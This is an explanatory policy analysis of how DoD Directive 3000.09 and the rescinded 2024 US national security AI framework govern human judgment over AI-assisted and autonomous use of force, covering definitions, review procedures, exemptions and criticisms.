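# Human judgment over the use of force in the 2024 US national security AI framework and DoD Directive 3000.09

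## What are the two documents, and whom do they bind?

Two documents have shaped United States policy on human judgment in the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy on weapons that can carry out part or all of an attack without an operator's help. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* set rules for AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments with national security work. The White House issued it in October 2024 and rescinded it in June 2026.

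Both documents address who must decide, and how carefully, when AI helps to apply force. Suppose a commander wants to stop a column of trucks. Software may pick the trucks out of drone video, rank them above other targets, forecast how many civilians a strike would endanger, and steer the missile. At each step, a person could make the decision, check the software's output, or merely have the power to stop the software. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The framework covered some of the software that people consult before anyone fires, and left AI inside weapon systems to the directive.

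### Orders inside the executive branch

Both documents are instructions from executive branch officials to other officials, and neither is a statute. They differ mainly in who issues them and who can rescind them.

President Biden ordered the framework by name in a presidential memorandum, which is a written order from the president to the heads of departments and agencies. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually cited as NSM-25, also set the framework's minimum contents, including a list of forbidden uses and safeguards for "high-impact" ones. A later president can undo such a memorandum with another, as President Trump did. One sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

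The framework ranked below the memorandum, NSM-25, and supplied the detail. NSM-25 gave the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, where the second-ranking officials of the security departments meet, the power to approve and review the framework. A revision therefore did not need the president's signature, but the Pentagon could not rewrite the text alone. Each department head could, however, independently add categories to the framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses.

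A DoD directive sets standing policy for the Defense Department and assigns duties to its offices. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which came from the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The Department's leaders can reissue it without the consent of any other agency, and the president can order them to, as NSPM-11 shows. Congress has no vote, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the Secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

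Outsiders cannot enforce any of these texts. Footnote 2 of the framework disclaimed any right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, its agencies or its staff, and both presidential memoranda carry the same disclaimer. The directive has no such clause, but it assigns duties only to officials and offices of the Department and gives no one else a way to enforce them. The family of someone killed in a strike could not sue on the ground that the operator had exercised less judgment than the directive requires. Compliance depends on superiors, internal reviewers and, more remotely, Congress. The law of war binds US forces independently of the directive and the framework, which both repeated that obligation.

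### From 2012 to 2026

The directive is more than a decade older than the framework. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. It already contained the sentence on appropriate levels of human judgment. A May 2017 amendment corrected only titles and references. When the Department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, it changed only "shall" to "will" in that sentence and added provisions on AI in weapons.

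NSM-25 and the framework followed on 24 October 2024. The framework lasted a little over nineteen months, until President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 is addressed to a "Secretary of War" because a September 2025 executive order gave the Defense Department a second name, the Department of War. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the new memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

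NSPM-11 leaves the directive in force, unlike the framework, and orders the Secretary to issue an update within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026, but no updated text appears to be public, so the definitions below come from the January 2023 version.

### AI and autonomy are different things

The two documents use different criteria to classify technology. The framework concerned AI. Both presidential memoranda use a definition of AI from federal law, which NSM-25 adopts through an earlier executive order. The definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The directive concerns autonomy. As the Congressional Research Service points out, it classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less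 by how sophisticated the weapons are.

A weapon can therefore be autonomous with no modern AI in it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis in the online security law journal Just Security, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy. From the early 1990s, this drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, which arguably made it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A defense official quoted in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) expected AI to play a growing role but noted that "not all autonomous weapon systems" would incorporate it.

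The reverse case, AI that is not itself a weapon, matters more here. A program that processes intelligence reports and gives an analyst a ranked list of buildings to bomb may be very advanced AI, but it has no warhead and does not fire anything.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive's glossary defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) with no further action by an operator. Just Security gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that can circle over an area before diving at a target). Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, choose and attack a target with no operator involved.

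An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let its operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It can still choose and attack targets on its own. One use envisaged in the directive is defending a ship or base against incoming weapons that arrive too fast, or in numbers too large, for a person to approve every shot.

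A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. One example is a homing missile that flies itself to an aircraft a pilot has selected. The glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automatically acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target in the final stage, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. A weapon can therefore automate much of its work and still count as semi-autonomous.

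Commentators often describe these classes by saying that a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" when nobody supervises. The directive does not use these phrases, which are less precise than its definitions.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do, so plenty of hardware could meet both definitions. One example, discussed in Just Security, is the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each target, which is how a semi-autonomous weapon works. Under the directive, a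 weapon with a mode in which it is meant to act autonomously needs review by senior officials even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode, though some defensive and non-lethal uses are exempt.

### What counts as selecting a target

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on target selection, which the directive's glossary defines as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Recognizing that an object is a tank doesn't count as selection unless that particular tank is also identified as the one to attack.

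An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of individual targets. The directive describes this as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks, or flotilla of vessels. It excludes general classes of targets and types of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who sends a munition to hit the six tanks on the north road has selected a group. If the order is to hit any tank of that model within twenty kilometers, the munition selects the targets.

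Just Security argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be. This criticism seems overstated for very broad orders ("any armored vehicle"), because the glossary explicitly rules out general classes. It is much stronger for groups that change after the operator has selected them. In the article's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The glossary has no rule on whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or on how long a selection remains valid. The operator did select those tanks as a formation, but the formation no longer exists, and a drone that decides which of the vehicles now in view used to be part of it is making a judgment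 that nobody made at launch.

### The steps of targeting

Selection is one moment in a longer process that soldiers call the "kill chain". US forces commonly divide it into six steps when they deal with targets that appear during an operation:

- Find: sensors or intelligence reports pick up something that may be a target.
- Fix: analysts establish where it is and what it is.
- Track: sensors keep its position current while it moves.
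- Target: the commander's staff choose a weapon, check the law and the rules of engagement, forecast the harm to civilians and civilian objects, and obtain a decision to strike.
- Engage: someone gives the order and the weapon attacks.
- Assess: analysts work out what the strike hit and whether to repeat it.

The forecast of civilian harm in the fourth step is called collateral damage estimation. Mistakes in earlier steps tend to carry over into later ones. If an analyst labels a bus as a troop carrier at the second step, a careful officer at the fourth can follow every rule and still rely on that false label.

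AI can contribute to any of the six. Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, or estimates what a strike would do, without itself applying force, is targeting decision support. The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so whether it covers such software depends on the meaning of "weapon system", a term it takes from the Department's dictionary of military terms. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes updating the definition so that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal suggests that most people read the present definition as leaving such software out.

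### Who had to comply

The framework applied wherever an agency used AI as a component of a national security system. Federal information-security law, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), uses that term for government information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or similar missions. A separate memorandum from the White House budget office, M-24-10, covered other federal uses of AI. Together, the two sets of rules were meant to cover every agency use.

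NSM-25 defined "covered agencies" as the members of the intelligence community, plus any other federal agency when it used AI in a national security system. The definition made one exception, for the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The framework's own list of department heads included the Secretaries of Defense, State, Energy, Treasury and Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Department heads had 180 days to issue or update guidance so that their components could apply the rules at working level.

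Within those agencies, the framework covered both new and existing AI, including AI that a contractor developed or used on the government's behalf. It applied only to the functions of an information system that relied on AI, so it would cover a tool that spotted vehicles in video but not the map display around it. A footnote exempted some activities, including research with no particular agency application, the evaluation of a product solely to decide whether to buy it, and controlled trials to meet the framework's own testing requirements.

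The directive binds only the Defense Department. It applies to every part of the Department, including the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, the inspector general, and the defense agencies and field activities. It covers weapons at every stage, from design and purchase to testing and use in combat, and applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover systems that are not weapons, cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

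The Defense Department had to follow both documents for nineteen months. So did the National Security Agency, which is both a defense agency and a member of the intelligence community. The Central Intelligence Agency is outside the Department, so the directive has never applied to it, but it had to follow the framework while the framework was in effect.

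## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require of a weapon?

The directive's central sentence, paragraph 1.2.a, requires the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to leave their commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase dates from 2012, when a Pentagon working group drafted the original directive. Paul Scharre, who led the group, now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The 2023 version of the directive was in force when the framework left AI in weapon systems to it. *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Scharre's line-by-line commentary on that version, calls the phrase a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

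The sentence primarily governs how the weapon is designed. Engineers could violate it years before a war, for instance by building a launcher whose screen marks a target with a red square but gives the operator no way to check what is inside. The weapon only has to *allow* judgment, and other paragraphs of the directive cover whether people use it. Those who authorize, direct or carry out an attack must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Where a weapon contains AI, the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

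### Duties from design to use

The directive turns the standard into more specific duties at each stage of a weapon's life. Designers must give trained operators a readily understandable interface that shows the system's status and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface should also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Scharre connects that requirement, new in 2023, to deep neural networks, whose workings are often opaque.

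A weapon must also finish its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The directive's 2012 version limited only time. Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". That seems right, but the directive gives no maximum for either. The Israeli Harpy, for example, can wait over a region for up to nine hours, and a weapon like it could comply if the commander wanted a nine-hour search of that region.

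Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through fast-track routes that normally involve less oversight from the Secretary's office. They continue after the initial operational tests because a software change could degrade a safety feature that worked before.

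The directive requires less assurance than it did in 2012. The 2012 version called for measures to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, while the current version calls for "sufficient confidence", which Scharre describes as a softer requirement. In a new glossary passage, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

The heads of the military departments must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment with the particular system. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN talks, explains the reason for this training. It cites studies of accidents in which Patriot air defense batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and concludes that failures often come from operator error, which better training could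 prevent.

Finally, the combatant commanders who run operations must use each weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval. They need specific approval before using a weapon in a way that its existing approval or exemption does not cover.

### No ban and no "human in the loop"

The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, made this point to reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The 2018 working paper describes the standard as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes targeting "decisions".

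Many people, including some military officers, have mistakenly believed that Pentagon policy requires a human to take part in the decision to engage a target. Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS paper, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, gives examples. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. Two months later, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that using lethal force against a person required a human in the decision-making process, and he thought this was well within current policy. Allen wrote that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a requirement.

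Pelini's statement was plainly wrong. Murray's is harder to judge, because "in that decision-making process" could mean that someone approves each target or only that someone decides to use the weapon. The directive does assume the latter. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the setting and choose to send the weapon into it, after which the weapon can act by itself. A person thus exercises judgment over the use of force without being in the loop for any particular target.

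*Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) recounts that Human Rights Watch mistook the 2012 version of the policy for the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Its ten-year lifespan made it look like a temporary halt, but all Pentagon directives have the same lifespan. Some Pentagon leaders treated the extra review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, so the policy may have discouraged some officials from proposing weapons that it permitted.

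### The official explanation of "appropriate"

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The fullest official explanation is the 2018 working paper, which discusses the 2012 version of the directive, where the phrase is the same.

According to the paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of a single weapon. Less human involvement may sometimes be better. The paper's examples are the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, which defend ships, and the Patriot system on land. All three have autonomous functions that help them hit incoming missiles or other projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could by hand.

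The paper also separates judgment from control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. Conversely, automation can take over basic tasks and leave the operator more time to understand the wider situation. The paper cites an Air Force system that takes control from the pilot but still serves human intentions. It flies the aircraft when a collision with the ground is imminent, then hands control back.

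On this view, people can exercise much of their judgment before a weapon starts searching for targets. A commander might confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a lawful target, the weapon is, according to the paper, comparable to artillery fired at an area. Designers might instead program a weapon to attack only the sources of signals that civilian objects do not normally emit, such as enemy radar emissions. The commander, not the machine, has to judge whether something is a military objective under the law of war, and remains accountable for that judgment.

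The US government went further in written comments to the same talks two years later. Among the ways of using autonomy in weapons, the United States (2020) listed selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. In the American sense, a person can therefore exercise judgment over the use of force without knowing which specific targets the weapon will hit, but must know roughly what kinds of thing it will attack, where and for how long.

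Some descriptions of the standard make it stricter than this. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law of war center at West Point, says that in practice commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand, intervene in and override a system. The directive partly supports that reading, since it requires procedures for deactivating functions, and its AI principles call for the ability to disengage deployed systems that show unintended behavior. But the directive makes the ability to stop an attack under way a defining feature only of operator-supervised weapons, and it also allows autonomous weapons outside that class. A munition that loses radio contact after launch could be allowed if it passes the senior review.

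### How the senior review works

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes between several checks that new US weapons go through. A legal review, which US policy has required since 1974, determines whether forces could lawfully use the weapon. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do. Certain autonomous weapons also go through a senior review, which determines whether they satisfy DoD Directive 3000.09.

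The review begins when the part of the Pentagon that wants the weapon, usually a military service, sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the testing, legal, AI and acquisition offices and the Joint Staff, supports the senior officials but does not make the decision. It can also advise a service on whether a weapon needs the review. Scharre notes that under the 2012 version of the directive, it wasn't clear how to start a review or even whom to ask.

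Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For major programs, formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B. For others it starts after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work and early experiments come earlier, so the review does not reach them. The three officials must verify that:

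1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment, given how the service plans to use the weapon.
2. The weapon will complete attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask for more input.
3. The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets.
4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity minimize the probability and consequences of failure.
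5. Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended attack or outside interference could do.
6. Plans exist to follow the AI ethical principles and the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, if the weapon contains AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The weapon needs approval again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment now replaces the research official, while the Policy official and the Vice Chairman take part again. They must verify that:

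1. The weapon, its interface, and the accompanying doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed people to exercise appropriate levels of judgment and to use the weapon lawfully and with care.
2. The safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures.
3. Testers have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior.
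4. Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.
5. Trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and activate or deactivate its functions.
6. Deployment and use of any AI in the weapon will follow the ethical principles and the responsible AI strategy.
7. Lawyers have completed the legal review.

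Before development, the officials examine designs and plans to see whether the weapon can be expected to allow human judgment. Before fielding, they check whether tests and training have demonstrated that it does. The fielding list has no separate item on risks to non-targets, so these would have to come up under the legal review, the tests, or the check on lawful use.

Review is harder for AI that changes after approval. In 2022 Allen warned that if every retraining of a machine learning model restarted the review, a formidable barrier could become insurmountable. The 2023 version of the directive addresses this by requiring a new review of a modified weapon only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This helps with routine updates, but "substantially" may be difficult to apply to a neural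 network. Wood and Hamilton point out that even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behavior significantly, and that testing can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version. They reject curtailing the review and instead propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development.

### The flow chart applied to five weapons

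Paragraph 1.2.d lists four kinds of weapon that do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with personnel, against objects in "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects.
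- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for instance a device that stalls an engine with radio waves.

The directive's term for objects is "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. A flow chart presents the exemptions as yes-or-no questions and includes another on whether an earlier senior review already covers the weapon. If any answer is "yes", the program returns to the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise, the senior officials must review it.

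A homing missile that a pilot fires at an aircraft the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The same is true of "fire and forget" missiles, including those that lock on to the target only after launch. Under the glossary's definition, these missiles rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only what the operator selected. Much of the human judgment is therefore knowing what else might be flying nearby.

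A ship's supervised defense against incoming missiles is autonomous under the directive but exempt, because an operator can intervene, the targets are objects, the ship has a crew, and the attack leaves little time to respond. The exemption applies only to this use, so it would not cover using the same system to search for and attack trucks on shore.

A loitering munition that searches an area for a particular model of tank needs the review unless an earlier approval covers it. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so the munition counts as selecting its own targets. It is also lethal and is not used for defense. Adding a screen and an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the review because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

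Suppose the manufacturer gives that munition a second mode, in which it finds a tank and waits for the operator to confirm the attack. The munition still needs the review because one of its modes is autonomous, even if the unit expects to use the other nearly every time. The service could avoid the review by buying a version that only works with confirmation. If a later software update added the autonomous mode, that version would need approval, because the directive requires it for autonomous modifications of non-autonomous weapons.

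The last case is a supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base. It is exempt for much the same reasons as the ship's defenses: it attacks objects, an operator can stop it, and it protects an installation with people in it from a fast or massed attack. Colonel Pelini's office dealt with this kind of weapon, which is why Allen found the colonel's mistake so remarkable. The gun would lose its exemption if the operator could not intervene, or if it also targeted the people launching the drones.

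These results depend on words that can be read broadly. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles relies heavily on the word "defending". Almost any weapon on a drone deep in enemy territory could count as defending the drone, and an enemy tank is an object even though it has people inside. Scharre also noticed that this exemption omits the limit to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Kallenborn's worry therefore has a basis in the text, though it would be hard to describe a robot that went looking for tanks as defending itself.

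The 2023 version also lets a supervised weapon protect an installation over a network without being located there. According to Scharre, the 2012 text required people near the weapon who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Breaking Defense concluded that the weapon may now keep firing if the network fails and nobody is on site. The directive does not say so expressly, and the exemption contains no explicit rule for a lost connection. But the exemption applies only to weapons whose design lets operators intervene, even after a failure, so reviewers could object to a weapon that operators could not stop whenever its link dropped.

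### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. The Vice Chairman or any one of the three under secretaries who take part in reviews may request a waiver. Scharre calls the provision an escape clause and notes that the 2012 version joined the list of officials who could request a waiver with "and", while the new version uses "or". In theory, one official can now make the request without the agreement of the others.

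The waiver covers paragraph 1.2.c and Section 4, which contain the approvals and the two lists of checks. It does not cover paragraph 1.2.a, the testing rules in Section 3, or the duty to conduct legal reviews. A weapon fielded under a waiver must therefore still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but three senior officials no longer have to verify that it does. A 2025 defense law requires that Congress be notified of each waiver.

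### Is the standard too loose?

In a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It objected that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The Arms Control Association, a Washington organization that follows weapons policy, also observed that the new version still does not clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment."

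The complaint about content is fair, since the directive sets no minimum that every weapon must meet, such as a person's approval of each target or a maximum delay between the decision and the attack. The nearest thing to a clear example of failure, an operator who reflexively presses a button, appears only in the 2018 paper. The directive is clearer about who decides. The officials who conduct the senior review decide for weapons that need it, and decisions about exempt weapons stay within the ordinary acquisition process. The weaker point is that the service that wants a weapon must first judge whether the review applies. The 2023 version adds a requirement to document any claim to an exemption, which Scharre compares to a box that officials must now check.

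The United States defends flexibility by pointing to the variety of weapons and the pace of change. Requiring approval of every shot could suit an infantry drone but would make a ship's missile defense useless. The US paper adds that new technology could soon make any detailed international standard obsolete. The argument is persuasive against a single rule for all weapons, but less so against separate minimum requirements for different uses. The directive already comes close to having these, because its exemptions treat defense differently from attack and objects differently from people.

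Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, senior officials could approve or reject either kind after a review, and either could go ahead without their approval if the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. Mary Wareham, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint", and the Pentagon's own statements support her view.

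Part of the dispute concerns the word "control", which the 2023 revision removed in several places. Human Rights Watch prefers it to "judgment" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. An unnamed Pentagon official told civil society groups in January 2023 that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that removing it was "cleaner". The deletions may change the policy less than they appear to. One deleted phrase concerned loss of control to unauthorized parties, and the new text still requires protection against such parties interfering with a weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets.

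Another of the organization's objections seems mistaken. It argued that a revised definition of "unintended engagement" would neglect civilian harm from an attack on the intended target, but the 2023 definition, like the old one, explicitly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

The two sides disagree most about when a person has to exercise judgment. The law of war prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Human Rights Watch (2025) told UN negotiators that the user of an autonomous weapon must weigh harm against advantage at the time of the specific attack, because circumstances change quickly, and that people should exercise control then and "not long before". For example, a commander might send out a radar-hunting drone at dawn, after checking that the area contains only military sites. If a field hospital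 opens beside one of the radars by early afternoon, nobody will have weighed the risk to it, even though the commander's judgment at dawn was sound.

The 2018 US paper accepts that even an attack on an authorized target may become unintended if the facts change significantly after authorization, for example because the parties agree to a ceasefire. It relies on the directive's time limit to keep the attack close to what the commander intended. That helps only if the limit is short enough for the place. Nine hours may be reasonable over open sea but reckless over a town, and the directive leaves the choice to commanders, designers and reviewers. Human Rights Watch has the stronger case where civilians move about, while the American approach works better where the surroundings change slowly or only military objects emit the signal the weapon seeks.

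The US government has also resisted making either "judgment" or "control" a requirement of international law. Its delegation said in a September 2020 statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), that the law of war contains no requirement for "human control" as such. The law requires distinction between military and civilian targets, proportionality, and precautions to protect civilians. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that when negotiators later considered the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the US delegation disputed that it was a settled concept or a legal requirement. The delegation complained that states interpret such terms differently, a complaint critics also make about "appropriate levels of human judgment".

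### How many reviews have taken place?

There is no public figure for how many weapons have undergone the senior review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had so far "been required to undergo" it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had the characteristics that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation is plausible because the directive exempts the best-known US systems with autonomous modes from review when crews use them for defense.

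Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had even tried to get a weapon approved. He took this as perhaps the strongest proof that the approval process was rigorous, but it is weak proof, because the same article describes officers who misunderstood the policy, and Scharre's account of the 2012 version suggests that some officials wouldn't have known where to apply.

The Pentagon became less forthcoming after that. At the January 2023 briefing for civil society, an official was asked whether any weapons had gone through a review and declined to comment on individual weapons. Spokespeople repeatedly gave the same answer that year and offered no explicit reason, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. At a conference in August 2023, though, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told the news site that "we have started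 that process" but could say little more because "it's not unclassified".

This suggests that at least one review was under way by the summer of 2023, but it does not show which weapon was involved or whether the officials approved it. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders can read all fourteen checks, but no published decision shows how much human judgment the reviewers considered appropriate for a real weapon.

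## What did the framework require of high-impact AI?

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* sorted uses of AI by risk across every agency it covered, whereas the directive's senior review examines one weapon at a time. The framework prohibited some uses and allowed uses it called high-impact only if the agency followed a list of minimum practices. Uses that affected federal personnel required the same practices plus a few more, such as telling people when AI had informed a decision against them. The framework encouraged but did not require agencies to apply the practices to all other AI.

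### The two tiers

Few of the framework's nine prohibitions were absolute. Two covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Others had exceptions. An agency could circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output if it gave readers sufficient warning, and it could use AI to infer a person's emotional state for a "lawful and justified reason". Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, argue that officials could read "lawful and justified" as permitting emotion detection in combat operations. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) found only a few blanket bans, including one on nuclear weapons.

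The framework listed seven high-impact uses, some of them milder versions of prohibited uses. For example, AI could not make the final decision on someone's immigration status, but it could heavily influence that decision if the agency followed the minimum practices. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive those practices for up to a year at a time. Waivers were not available for prohibited uses, according to Liang's article for the Arms Control Association, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

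### Two tests for "high-impact"

The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25, 2024) set the first test for high-impact AI. A use qualified if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to things such as national security, human rights, international norms or safety.

Because the phrase is "a principal basis," a decision can have more than one. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a warehouse because an AI tool labeled it an arms depot and an informant said the same. The tool's output is plausibly a principal basis for the strike, even though the informant's report is another. If the tool had only drawn attention to the warehouse, and analysts had then spent two weeks confirming its use from other sources, the agency could reasonably have argued that the AI's output was not a principal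 basis.

Under the second test, the framework presumed that a use was high-impact if the AI "controls or significantly influences the outcomes" of an activity on its list. This test was easier to meet than the first, since an output can significantly influence a result without being a principal basis for it. But it covered only the listed activities, while the first test could apply to any activity.

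Human approval did not exempt a use from either test. A person who signs off on a strike may still be relying mainly on the software's output. Each agency classified its own uses, but the framework did not define "significantly" or explain how an agency could rebut the presumption. Its civilian counterpart, the budget office's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, was clearer about rebuttal, allowing a Chief AI Officer to set aside a similar presumption with adequate justification.

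### Where the framework mentioned force

The framework opened by pledging that the government would "employ force informed by AI systems" only in compliance with applicable law and policy. It named international humanitarian law (the law of war), human rights law and the government's existing frameworks for responsible AI. The pledge added no new limit on force, but it acknowledged that AI can shape an attack without being part of the weapon.

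The framework also ordered that military uses of AI "shall adhere" to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States announced on 9 November 2023. The declaration is a political commitment between states and is not legally binding, but the word "shall" required American agencies to follow its principles and measures, at least while the framework lasted.

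Several entries on the high-impact list could involve force. One was tracking or identifying people in real time for military or police action using only biometrics, which are physical traits such as a face, a fingerprint or a way of walking. This entry would have covered a drone that followed a man through a market by his face alone so that soldiers could seize or attack him. If the software had also used his phone signal, the entry would not have applied, and the agency would have had to check whether the use was high-impact under the general test or another entry.

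Another entry covered classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist or other national security threat, where this could inform decisions affecting the person's safety, liberty or rights. It was broader because the classification only had to *inform* the later decision. A program that scored the men in a city by how likely they were to belong to an armed group would have been presumptively high-impact if the scores could lead to a raid or a strike. Neither entry mentioned objects, such as rocket launchers or bridges, so software that identified only objects was high-impact only if it met the general test.

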